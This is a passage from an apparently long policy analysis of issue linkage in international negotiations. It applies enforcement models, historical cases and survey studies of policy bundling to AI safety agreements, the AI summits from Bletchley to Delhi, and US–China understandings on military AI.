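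*g* × (*δ* + *δ*² + *δ*³ + …) = *g* × *δ* / (1 − *δ*).

With a discount factor of 0.5, the fraction is 1, so the future loss equals one year's gain from cooperation. The next table applies this to a trade accord and an AI accord between two states in the same position.

| Arrangement | Future loss from cheating | Temptation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade accord alone | 6 | 4 | Holds, with 2 to spare |
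| AI accord alone | 3 | 4 | Fails by 1 |
| Linked accords | 9 | 8 | Both hold |
| Linked accords, AI temptation of 6 | 9 | 10 | Both fail |

When the accords are linked, each state responds to a breach of either one by ending both. A state that intends to cheat may as well cheat on both, which gains it 8 but loses it 9. Cheating only on AI would gain it 4 and still lose it 9. The trade accord had more deterrence than it needed, and linking the two uses the surplus to help deter cheating on AI. Spagnolo (2001), in *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation*, calls this surplus "slack enforcing power".

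The last row shows the danger of linking the two accords. Suppose a technical advance makes a secret AI project more valuable, raising the temptation to break the AI accord from 4 to 6. The trade accord would have survived on its own, but under an all-or-nothing link both accords collapse. A government that cares about trade therefore has good reason to hesitate before linking it to a technology whose value is rising quickly.

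The result also depends on how much governments care about the future. If the discount factor is 0.6, the future loss from breaking the AI accord rises to 4.5, and the accord holds without linkage. If it is 0.4, the trade accord has no slack, and linkage fails because the future loss from breaking both accords is 2 less than the immediate gain. A leader who expects to lose the next election, or to win the AI race within a year, may have a very low discount factor.

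Susanne Lohmann extended the idea to domestic politics in *Linkage Politics* (1997). In her model, a leader who breaks an international promise may also lose cooperation at home, and one who breaks a domestic promise may lose cooperation abroad. A government with a strong reason to keep its promises to its own legislature has a "credibility surplus" that can make up for a weak reason to keep its promises to a foreign rival. For example, a legislature might make funding for a popular research programme depend on compliance with an AI accord. Lohmann also allowed third parties to punish a breach, and she identified conditions under which a government does better to keep domestic and international issues separate.

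Conconi explains that identical states gain nothing by enforcing two identical, independent agreements with a common punishment, because the temptation to cheat grows exactly as much as the loss from punishment. If that loss falls short of the temptation by 1 in each of two AI accords, it falls short by 2 when they are linked. Slack in an agreement also usually has another use, as work by the economist Nuno Limão suggests. When the linked policies are independent of each other, more cooperation on one means less on the other. In the example, the two states could have used the spare 2 to support deeper tariff cuts, which would have been more tempting to break. Once they use it to protect the AI accord, they cannot sustain those cuts.

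Limão found that linkage can strengthen both policies when they reinforce each other. In his model of tariffs and pollution taxes, this requires pollution that crosses borders, governments that care a great deal about it, and weak lobbies for industries that compete with imports.

### When a link weakens cooperation

Spagnolo's results depend on whether gains on one issue change the value of gains on the other. Issues are *separable* if they do not, as in the table above, and *substitutes* if a gain on one makes a further gain on the other less valuable. If trade and AI are substitutes, a government that has already profited from cheating on trade benefits less from also cheating on AI, and losing both accords at once hurts it more than the sum of the separate losses. Linkage therefore works even better for substitutes than for separable issues.

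Two gains are *complements* when each makes the other more valuable. A state might profit more from secretly building both a banned AI system and banned missiles than from the two separately, if the system could guide the missiles. In an earlier paper, *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, Spagnolo concluded that linking complements instead reduces the power to enforce an agreement. His 2001 revision qualifies this conclusion, because a state can break two separate treaties on the same day, so keeping them separate does not remove the temptation to break both.

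Separating the issues helps only if it stops the state from coordinating its cheating. Spagnolo imagines a government that gives each policy to an independent agency, as many countries do with their central banks. Linkage may then do harm if the complementary issues have similar amounts of enforcement power, independent agencies would prevent a simultaneous breach, and linking the issues would make such independence impossible. If the agencies can remain independent under a linked treaty, combining linkage with independent agencies works best.

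Spagnolo's model makes one large agreement look better than it would be in practice. He deliberately left out the burdens of negotiation, bureaucracy and complexity, and he assumed that each state knows everything relevant about the other. He noted that real governments seem to prefer separate treaties, such as one for chemicals that damage the ozone layer and another for whales. The burdens he left out may explain much of this preference.

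Requiring countries to link issues raises a further problem. In *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations*, Conconi and Perroni (2001) distinguished linkage, which countries may choose, from a "tie-in", which forbids them to sign an agreement on one issue alone. They modelled three identical countries that trade with one another and are affected by the same pollution, to test whether a full agreement on both trade and pollution would survive.

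In one version of the model, linking the trade and pollution accords keeps all three countries in both. Each country scores 0.722 if all three cooperate on everything. Without the link, a country that leaves only the pollution accord scores 0.742, because it still benefits from the others' efforts. The others have no good way to punish it, since giving up their own pollution accord would hurt them too. With the link, the country would have to leave the trade accord as well, which would lower its score to 0.642, so it stays in both.

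In another version, where trade matters less, linking the trade and pollution accords destroys the agreement. Each country scores 0.907 under full cooperation, but a country that leaves both accords scores 0.923 if the other two keep cooperating on both. Without linkage, the other two would end their pollution accord and keep their trade accord, which would raise their own scores from 0.866 to 0.868. The deserter would then score only 0.859, so it does not leave. With linkage, the other two must either keep both accords or end both. Ending both would lower their scores from 0.866 to 0.863, so they keep both, and the deserter scores 0.923 instead of 0.907.

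Conconi and Perroni tried 190 combinations of settings in their model. The tie-in affected the stability of the full agreement in 37% of them. It helped in nine out of ten of those cases, and in the rest it broke an agreement that would otherwise have held. These proportions depend on the settings they chose and don't show how often tie-ins help in practice. Some results also changed when they altered the rules for dividing the gains. They concluded that tie-ins can help with environmental problems that are small compared with the trade at stake, but are more likely to hinder agreement on large ones such as climate change. If governments think AI could decide who leads the world, the threat of losing some trade may be too small to keep them in an AI accord, and a compulsory tie-in could prevent the more flexible responses they need.

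States can also use linkage to try to bring outsiders in, by tying a problem that tempts countries to free-ride, such as climate change, to benefits that members can deny to outsiders, such as open markets. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, argue that this creates at best a coordination game, in which joining makes sense if enough others join, but so does staying out if everyone expects the effort to fail. *Issue linkage* (2022) adds that when the issues are independent, linking them reduces overall welfare unless members can exclude outsiders almost completely from the attached benefit.

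### Evidence from alliances and farm trade

Testing whether linkage works requires data on failed negotiations as well as successful ones, but treaty collections contain only the successes. For *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) therefore searched diplomatic histories for failed attempts to form European military alliances and added them to an existing database of alliance treaties. Trade and defence suited the test because states usually negotiate them separately, so a trade offer in alliance talks is probably a bargaining move. Poast then used matching to compare negotiations that included a trade offer with otherwise similar negotiations that did not.

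Between 1860 and 1945, a trade offer raised the probability of an alliance by 36 percentage points, according to *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, Poast's doctoral dissertation. Historians may have failed to record some offers that led nowhere, which would make linkage look more effective than it was. After allowing for this, Poast put the largest possible effect at 23 points, which would still be substantial.

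However, the estimate depends on very few cases. The full collection for 1815 to 1945 contains 308 negotiations, of which 181 ended in an alliance. Only 20 included an economic offer, and only 12 of those offers concerned trade. In one failed negotiation in 1816, Spain wanted British help against rebellions in its colonies but refused Britain's demand to open the colonies to trade.

For the years 1815 to 1859, the same method gives the opposite result. Trade offers lowered the probability of agreement by 51 percentage points, though the sample is so small that the figure deserves little trust. Linkage works only if the other side wants what is offered, and many governments before 1860 did not regard trade concessions as valuable, which plausibly explains the result. Free-trade agreements became a normal part of European diplomacy only after Britain and France signed one that year.

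Poast's dissertation also examines whether alliances with trade provisions lasted better under pressure, using buffer states, which lie between two rivals and run a high risk of invasion. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions were invaded and occupied less often than other buffer states, and their allies were less likely to break the terms opportunistically. This fits the theory of enforcement linkage. But these agreements joined friends against a common enemy, whereas an AI accord between great powers would have to restrain rivals.

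The obstacle to farm trade deals is usually domestic politics. Farmers in Japan and Europe have fought hard to keep out foreign food, and few other groups care enough to oppose them. Davis (2001), in *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions*, argued that linkage brings other groups into the domestic debate. If a deal on industrial goods depends on a deal on food, manufacturers stand to lose export markets when their government protects its farmers, so they lobby for farm concessions they would otherwise have ignored.

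*International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (Davis, 2004) examined issue linkage in American negotiations with Japan and the European Union from 1970 to 1999. The statistical analysis indicated that linking farm and industrial issues encouraged liberalisation when the institution hosting the talks had built the link into the negotiations. A threat to hold up an industrial deal over rice is more believable when the rules require everyone to settle the two subjects together. In the Uruguay Round of world trade talks, for instance, members had to accept most of the agreements as a package. Japan partly opened its rice market, and Europe reduced its farm subsidies.

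Davis inferred the strength of the link from the setting of each negotiation rather than recording individual offers, so her results concern institutions more than tactics. In *Food Fights over Free Trade*, she added case studies and interviews with more than a hundred negotiators and politicians, which help to show how the pressure worked.

Linking issues does not always bring in new allies. Boram Lee, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, studied American efforts to build support for trade deals by including environmental terms. Groups tended to support the link if they had foreign ties that helped them press for enforcement, and to oppose it otherwise. An AI safety organisation might similarly reject a trade deal with an AI chapter if it doubted that anyone would enforce the chapter.

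### Textiles and Okinawa

President Richard Nixon tied Japanese textile exports to the future of Okinawa, an island that the United States had occupied since the Second World War. This case of linkage is unusually well documented because Nixon recorded his conversations and the staff of his adviser Henry Kissinger transcribed Kissinger's telephone calls. Musgrave (2010) used these records in *Entangling Alliances* to explain why Nixon linked the two issues.

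Prime Minister Eisaku Sato had publicly promised to get Okinawa back. The United States was willing to return it but wanted the right to use its bases there for nuclear weapons. Nixon also wanted Japan to limit its textile exports. Southern mill owners had helped him win the 1968 election, and he feared that Congress would pass much broader trade restrictions if he did nothing. Sato could not concede on textiles alone, because textile exporters were an important part of his coalition.

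Around May 1969, Nixon decided to link Okinawa and textiles. Kissinger worked out the terms over a secret channel with Sato's envoy, Kei Wakaizumi. They called each other "Dr. Jones" and "Mr. Yoshida", and called the issues "item 1" and "item 2". They also scripted the order in which the two leaders would make and reject proposals at their summit that November. Nixon got the nuclear provisions and a promise to restrain textile exports. Both remained secret at Japan's insistence.

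Sato then failed to deliver for almost two years. The textile industry and its supporters resisted, and Sato apologised to Nixon and promised again. Meanwhile, members of Congress threatened to impose new tariffs and to block the return of Okinawa. In August 1971 Nixon put a surcharge on imports, and in September he gave Japan's foreign minister a deadline of 15 October. Japan signed the textile agreement that day, and the Senate approved the Okinawa treaty on 10 November.

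In Musgrave's model of the bargain, the president decides what to propose, and Congress and the foreign government can each veto it. Either issue alone may be stuck because Congress or the foreign government would reject any change. By combining the issues, the president can offer each of them a gain on one to make up for its loss on the other. Nixon did this mainly for his own political benefit. In April 1971 he asked whether textiles were worth it and answered himself, "Not at all."

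The link did win a promise that Japan had refused to make on textiles alone. Its contribution to the final settlement is less clear, because by then Nixon had added the surcharge and the deadline. The bargain was also worthwhile for Sato but not for the textile companies, which bore its cost. The manufacturers Davis describes knew what they would lose if the farm talks failed, but secrecy in the Okinawa case made it harder for Japanese who wanted the island back to pressure the mills. An AI accord could have the same problem if a foreign ministry got the benefits and a few AI companies bore the costs.

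### Negotiators choose when to link

Musgrave also studied two cases in which Nixon did not use linkage, and they suggest it is a less reliable tool for a powerful country than Okinawa alone would imply. Taiwan's textile exports were also growing, and Taiwan depended on American protection. In April 1971 Treasury Secretary John Connally suggested threatening to withdraw troops, but Nixon refused because the threat might upset his secret approach to China, which he called a "much bigger game". The administration wanted trade concessions from Canada but had nothing to threaten, since the United States could hardly stop defending its neighbour.

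So Nixon linked issues when he had leverage and nothing more important to protect. This creates selection bias, because linked talks already differ from unlinked ones before the link is offered. Comparing the two will overstate the benefit of linkage if negotiators offer it mainly when a deal is already close, and understate it if they offer it mainly when talks are failing.

Matching corrects only for differences that the researcher can measure, such as army size or a shared border, and not for an ambassador's private sense that the other side was ready to sign. Davis's evidence has a related weakness, because governments may agree to a broad trade round when they are already willing to open their markets. Conconi notes a more sceptical literature, in which linked provisions are often symbolic or make agreements less effective.

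Linkage offers can also fail without leaving a treaty to study. The Obama administration told Slovenia to accept a prisoner from Guantánamo Bay if it wanted a meeting with the president, and the exchange never took place. The evidence shows that linkage can help, but it does not support applying Poast's 36 points, or even 23, to a negotiation about AI.

### What an AI agreement would need

Linkage can produce an AI agreement only if the rival government wants something that the other government values less than the AI limit. Both governments must also be able to get the whole deal approved at home, and putting a package to voters raises separate problems.

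The concession must also be something a government can take back. A supplier can switch off access to computing power over the internet, but it can't take back a copy of a trained AI model, because the recipient keeps the file. The order of negotiations matters for the same reason. In a model that Conconi reviews, countries that export polluting goods prefer to secure free trade before they discuss pollution, because they can then bargain from a stronger position. A state that received all the technology it wanted before accepting any AI limit would have a similar advantage.

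The treaty must also make the link enforceable. Conconi describes a comparison in which 14 European Union trade agreements had almost four times as many provisions on subjects outside the World Trade Organization's mandate as 14 American ones, but many of the European provisions created no legally enforceable duty. An AI chapter of that kind would put AI and trade in the same treaty without creating an enforceable link between them.

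Verification may be the hardest condition to meet. In Spagnolo's model, punishment begins only after a state observes a breach. A new tariff is fairly easy to notice in customs records, but a secret training run or a stolen model leaves much less for outsiders to see. In the earlier example of linked accords, a state gains 4 by cheating on AI and loses 9 if both accords end. If inspectors catch a breach with probability *p*, the expected loss from cheating on AI is 9*p*. To deter cheating, that loss must be at least 4, so inspectors must catch at least about 44% of breaches. If they catch only 30%, the expected loss is 2.7, and the state will cheat on AI while still observing the trade accord.

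Without the link, even perfect inspection would not have saved this AI accord, because a state caught cheating would have lost only 3 in future benefits from it. Linkage therefore makes imperfect inspection more useful, but it also makes mistakes more harmful. If inspectors wrongly report a secret AI project, an all-or-nothing treaty ends a trade accord that both states were honouring. Negotiators could reduce this risk by requiring a second inspection before any penalty, or by suspending only part of the trade accord at first, provided the smaller penalty still outweighs the gain from cheating.

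## Narrow and broad agendas in AI diplomacy

Since 2023 governments have discussed AI at dedicated summits, at meetings mainly about trade, and in talks on weapons. The agendas have ranged from a single sentence about nuclear weapons to a declaration covering skills, energy and development. Comparing them gives only a rough test of whether AI safety does better alone or alongside other subjects, because the governments that chose the agendas had other reasons to agree or refuse.

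### Four AI summits

The summit series began in Britain with a meeting about the safety of *frontier AI*, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Later hosts widened the agenda.

| Summit | Main themes | Severe risks in the final text | Endorsed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Safety of frontier AI | Catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
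| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | Chemical and biological weapons, evasion of human oversight, a plan for risk thresholds | 27 countries and the EU, without China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Public-interest AI, jobs, energy, digital divides | A note of earlier voluntary commitments | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union, without the US or UK |
| Delhi, February 2026 | Development, access, skills, energy efficiency | A general call for secure and trustworthy AI | 86 countries and two organisations, including the US, UK and China |

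The British hosts wanted to identify the next steps for developing frontier AI safely, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They promised to study these risks together and develop policies for them, but each government could decide what its own policy would require. Britain produced more tangible results. Ministers told Parliament that they had launched an AI Safety Institute, arranged for Yoshua Bengio to lead a scientific report, and encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies.

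South Korea gave safety, innovation and inclusivity equal prominence. President Yoon Suk Yeol said AI's risks and opportunities must be balanced, The Asia Business Daily reported. Yet the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) went further on severe risks than the Bletchley text. Ministers described models that could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could deceive people or copy themselves without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. They also encouraged low-power chips, retraining for workers and better access to AI for small businesses.

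Seoul also produced narrower agreements. Ten countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which required them to publish, before the French summit, their plans for managing severe risks. The leaders noted these commitments in their declaration.

The Paris statement listed six priorities. Its signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, proposed a network of observatories on jobs, and announced a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. On safety, they praised the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity", such as disinformation, but did not mention biological weapons or loss of control.

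Business Standard (2025) reported that the United States and the United Kingdom had refused to sign the summit statement. Their reasons seem to have differed. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and warned against excessive regulation. The British government thought the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

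India organised the Delhi declaration around the principle of welfare and happiness for all. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) lists skills, wider access, trustworthiness and energy efficiency among its seven pillars. The United States and the United Kingdom signed this time, along with China and Russia, according to ThePrint (2026). The declaration called secure AI a foundation for trust and economic benefits. However, Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found that it contained only voluntary initiatives and no concrete commitments. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later counted 91 endorsements.

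### Did the wider agenda weaken safety commitments?

The promise to develop thresholds is the best test, because it was specific and had a deadline. The Paris statement contains no thresholds and does not mention the plan to write them, although it includes a paragraph praising the summit where governments had asked for them.

Other safety promises were better kept. The safety institutes met in San Francisco in November 2024, as planned, and Bengio's team published its full report in January 2025. Some companies, including Meta and Amazon, published their safety frameworks around the time of the Paris summit, while others missed the deadline. The Paris energy agenda also produced an observatory, which the International Energy Agency opened on 10 April 2025, the date Climate Action had reported.

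In all these cases, one organisation or a few willing ones could act without waiting for the rest. Setting thresholds required more than two dozen governments to agree on a standard that might stop a company from releasing a product. That difficulty may explain the failure better than the length of the agenda does.

The earlier summits are also evidence against blaming breadth alone. The Bletchley Declaration already mentioned food security, clean energy, biodiversity and climate, and welcomed help for developing countries. The Seoul summit had a wider formal agenda than Bletchley but produced a more detailed text on severe risks. Safety therefore stayed on the agenda alongside many other subjects when the host and the main participants wanted it there.

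The agenda for the Paris summit was set too early to be explained by the change of government in Washington. In May 2024, almost six months before the American election, the Seoul ministers were already calling the next meeting the "AI Action Summit", and France had dropped "safety" from the title. The change could still help explain other parts of what happened in Paris. Donald Trump had returned to office three weeks earlier, and Vance's speech left little hope that the United States would accept new safety rules.

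The hosts' aims explain more of the change. France wanted to attract AI companies, and President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to promote €109 billion of planned investment. India wanted to speak for countries that use AI but do not build the leading models. MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026) called the number of signatures a diplomatic victory for India. Commercial competition is hard to separate from these aims, since it gave both hosts a reason to hold a summit that would appeal to investors. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as strong on investment and weak on binding commitments.

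There is a reasonable case for the wider agenda. In Paris, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned against a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots". A country with no leading AI company to restrain has little to do at a summit devoted entirely to restraint. Broader texts did attract more governments. But the extra signatures help safety only if the signatories support something that would make AI safer, and the Delhi declaration required very little of them.

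Governments also never used the summits' broad agendas to bargain, with gains on one subject offsetting losses on another. A deal could have offered poorer countries computing power in return for backing safety tests, for example. The Paris and Delhi texts cover both development and safety but don't make either conditional on the other.

The wider agenda probably made it easier to drop the thresholds quietly, because France could present progress on energy and jobs as a success. A summit on safety alone would have made the omission embarrassing, but it probably would not have produced the thresholds, given the American position in February 2025. With only four summits, each under a different host, nobody can measure these effects separately.

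### The understanding on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The quotation is from the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), and Dawn reports that the official Chinese summary echoed it. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that this was the first time China had taken this position.

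The United States, Britain and France had already made similar commitments, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva that month. The two countries also co-sponsored each other's resolutions on AI at the United Nations, which the White House presented as groundwork for the Lima meeting. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called human control "a good place to start". According to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), he added that nobody feared either country was about to hand its weapons over to AI.

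The narrow subject probably helped. Negotiators had to agree about only one decision, not about what AI risk is or how capable a model should be, and neither country had to believe that the other was generally responsible with AI. Both militaries could also see how a machine's mistake might lead to a nuclear war.

But the understanding also required little of either side. Neither had to dismantle a system, admit inspectors or abandon a known plan. It also left out AI in warning systems. A rule for those systems would be just as narrow and concern the same causal connection, but it would affect equipment that armed forces might want. Neither the American nor the Chinese account of the leaders' meeting in November 2026 mentions such a rule. The lack of major concessions therefore looks at least as important as the narrow subject.

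In Lima, the leaders discussed nuclear command alongside regional conflicts and communication between their militaries. The readout also includes much vaguer promises to improve AI safety and develop military AI prudently. A broad meeting can evidently produce a narrow statement, which has an advantage over the vaguer promises because people can tell what would break it.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the meeting with making the discussion of AI more pragmatic. The rivalry was still intense. According to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026), the White House had accused Chinese organisations in a memo of stealing advanced AI from American companies on an industrial scale.

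American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue under Trump in September, while he publicly rejected guardrails, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. At a summit in Washington later that month, the two leaders made the dialogue official and agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises, though the Chinese statement had few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). These measures could help if one side mistakes an AI failure for an attack, but they don't limit what either side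 may build.

The most ambitious claim followed Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the leaders agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, which covers far more than nuclear weapons. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control but does not mention a military agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

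The new version is also harder to interpret. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but officials could argue for years about which operations are "major". A person can also count as "involved" in a strike after spending only a few seconds approving a list of targets. Both governments endorsed the same statement in 2024, but so far the only evidence that they agree on the broader 2026 version is Bessent's account.

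### Chips, tariffs and coal

AI now shares the diplomatic agenda with many other subjects, as the Washington summit in September 2026 showed. The two governments promised to keep working to lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods, and extended their trade truce by two months. China agreed to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028. The governments also discussed rare earths (metals needed to make magnets and electronics) and the chemicals used to make fentanyl.

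None of the published terms makes the AI channel depend on coal or tariffs, so the announcements contain no issue linkage between AI safety and trade.

AI chips, on the other hand, have been included in real bargains. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that a decision to let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China was part of a deal over rare-earth magnets. That December, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 in China if the American government received a quarter of the revenue. There is no public evidence that the United States asked for safety tests, limits on training or inspections in either deal.

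The timing of events in 2024 and 2026 suggests that the two governments have treated AI safety and chips as separate issues. Biden and Xi reached their nuclear understanding despite a continuing dispute over export controls. On the Monday before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again, including on Chinese customers who rent computing power in overseas data centres. Bessent still reported an understanding on military AI, and said it had "nothing to do with competition". If China had been offering restraint in return for chips, the new controls would probably have made it less willing to agree.

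Bessent also used safety as an argument for competing. In his view, American companies need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that thinks this way will hesitate to give up any of its lead, even in exchange for a promise of safer behaviour.

A private request for AI safety measures might stay hidden from the public, as Nixon's bargain over Okinawa did. But a secret promise would be difficult for companies to follow and for legislators to enforce.

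China wants things that the United States could offer. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Beijing as eager to prevent new tariffs and export controls. Chips are an awkward concession because they would give China more of the computing power that a safety agreement might try to limit. China may also be losing interest in them. Bessent said it had ordered few H200s while it tried to develop its own chips, although he thought it was probably many years behind.

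Tariff cuts would suit a safety bargain better. They cover ordinary goods such as food and holiday decorations, and either government can restore the tariffs if the other breaks the agreement. The cuts were not final after Shenzhen. AsiaOne reported that they and the fate of the truce appeared to be left for Trump and Xi's next meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The two leaders could in principle attach an AI condition then. The more likely danger for AI safety is that Washington will use its leverage to secure coal and farm exports, and have less to offer if it later wants limits on AI.

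### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

The talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, have had one of the narrowest agendas in AI diplomacy and have also been among the slowest. Governments discussed the subject for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states, before deciding in November 2026 to start drafting international rules.

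Before the final Geneva conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a rulebook. Nearly 100 countries supported talks on a binding ban, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026, but the members agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, stresses that the members could not agree on a mandate for a binding treaty.

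Part of the delay comes from the convention's consensus rule, which lets one country block a proposal that all the others support. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), campaigners blame Russia most for the obstruction but also accuse the United States of blocking stronger language. Both countries are developing autonomous weapons and want few restrictions on them. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement but accepted that others might view it less positively.

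The nuclear understanding is a useful comparison for a ban on autonomous weapons because both concern human control over weapons. A government gives up almost nothing it currently wants by keeping a person in charge of a nuclear launch, but a ban on autonomous weapons would take away drones that can keep fighting when an enemy jams their radio link to the operator. The nuclear understanding also needed only two governments to agree, and they did not have to write a treaty.

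A narrow agenda can advance quickly if its supporters are willing to proceed without some countries. Campaigners against landmines faced the same consensus rule in the same convention during the 1990s. In October 1996 Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside the convention, and they signed it 14 months later. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and several European members have recently withdrawn because they fear Russia.

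Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could take the same route if the drafting fails in 2028. The result might discourage many armies from buying such weapons, but it would not bind the countries that lead in developing them. To bring those countries in, negotiators would probably have to offer them something other than a ban they do not want.

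## What happens to support when policies are combined

When a bill combines several measures, voters can only support or oppose all of them together, and their answer may depend on which measure they have in mind. Unlike a government negotiating a deal, they cannot ask to replace a term they dislike.

The table gives invented scores for three voters considering a bill that would require safety tests for AI models and build up a stockpile of protective masks. A positive score means the voter likes the measure. In the last column, voters give double weight to any measure they dislike.

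| Voter | AI tests | Masks | Package, equal weights | Package, dislikes doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes masks, dislikes tests | −2 | +3 | +1 | −1 |
| Likes tests, dislikes masks | +3 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| Likes both | +2 | +1 | +3 | +3 |

Two of the three voters would support the tests if the sponsors proposed them alone. If voters weigh likes and dislikes equally, all three support the package, because the voter who dislikes the tests likes the masks enough to accept both. If dislikes count double, only the voter who likes both measures supports the package, so it is less popular than the tests alone.

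People's support for a package may also depend on more than their views of each measure in it. Fesenfeld (2022), in *The effects of policy design complexity on public support for climate policy*, tested this with 9,115 people in the United States and Germany, using policies to reduce meat eating and the use of fossil-fuel cars. Respondents thought that packages would cut pollution more effectively than single measures, but also that they would restrict people's lives more. Fesenfeld found that complexity can lead people to pay special attention to the most obvious costs, so a long list of measures may not hide an unpopular tax. But complexity did not fundamentally reverse people's preferences, and adding popular measures could still raise support for unpopular ones.

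### Packages that gained support

The best-known evidence in favour of packages comes from American climate policy. In the summer of 2019, the political scientists Parrish Bergquist, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed 2,476 Americans about climate programmes, some of which included social or economic measures. They used *conjoint experiments*, in which a computer assembles proposals from randomly chosen parts. One respondent might see a carbon tax with a job guarantee and affordable housing, while another sees a clean electricity rule with no economic measure. Because the other parts vary at random, researchers can compare support for proposals with a job guarantee to support for those with no economic measure, and attribute the difference to the guarantee. According to its abstract, the study included two such experiments covering 40 policies.

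Adding economic measures to climate policy raised support by an average of 12 percentage points, according to the researchers' summary quoted in Common Dreams (2020). These measures included a job guarantee, unionised clean-energy jobs and retraining for fossil-fuel workers. Social measures, such as affordable housing and a $15 minimum wage, raised support by an average of 11 points. Climate Advocacy Lab's *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action* gives a range of 6 to 14 points for the economic measures. The abstract also reports that linking climate policy to economic and social issues was particularly effective among people of colour.

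Democrats liked the economic measures more than Republicans did, but none of them lowered Republican support. Free college and government-run health insurance did, even though they made the package more popular overall. In an essay a few months before that summary, Stokes and Mildenberger (2020) wrote that combining climate policy with economic and social policy expanded support "even among Republicans". The later summary contains only the weaker claim that economic measures do not reduce Republican support.

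Adding climate policy can also raise support for other policies. In May 2020 the same researchers asked 1,049 Americans about relief packages for the coronavirus pandemic. Including investment in wind and solar power raised support for a package by 8.5 points without reducing it among Republicans. In *Americans want green spending in federal coronavirus recession relief packages*, Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes urged Congress to combine pandemic relief with climate policy.

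Many people like the general idea of combining policies. In *Voter Attitudes, Policy Preferences, and Climate Change*, a presentation to state legislators, Bergquist (2019) reported that 68% of respondents wanted climate policy to be part of a broader programme on issues such as jobs, education and healthcare, while only 18% preferred policies on climate change alone. But she headed another slide "Not all bundles are winners". The survey question listed popular issues without mentioning costs, so the result is weak evidence of how people would react to a particular bill.

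### Packages that lost support

Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*, found no combination that raised support. In August and September 2021 they randomly divided 2,521 American adults, half of them liberal and half conservative, into five groups. One group rated four climate policies alone: a carbon tax that returned the money to taxpayers, research funding, a tax incentive for clean energy, and a rule requiring 80% carbon-free electricity by 2030. The other groups rated the same policies, each combined with one further measure.

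Respondents answered on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 1 (strongly support), with two steps in between. The table's columns for liberals and conservatives leave out people who described themselves as only "somewhat" liberal or conservative.

| Added measure | Change in overall support | Liberals | Conservatives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Social justice | −0.05 | 0.725 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
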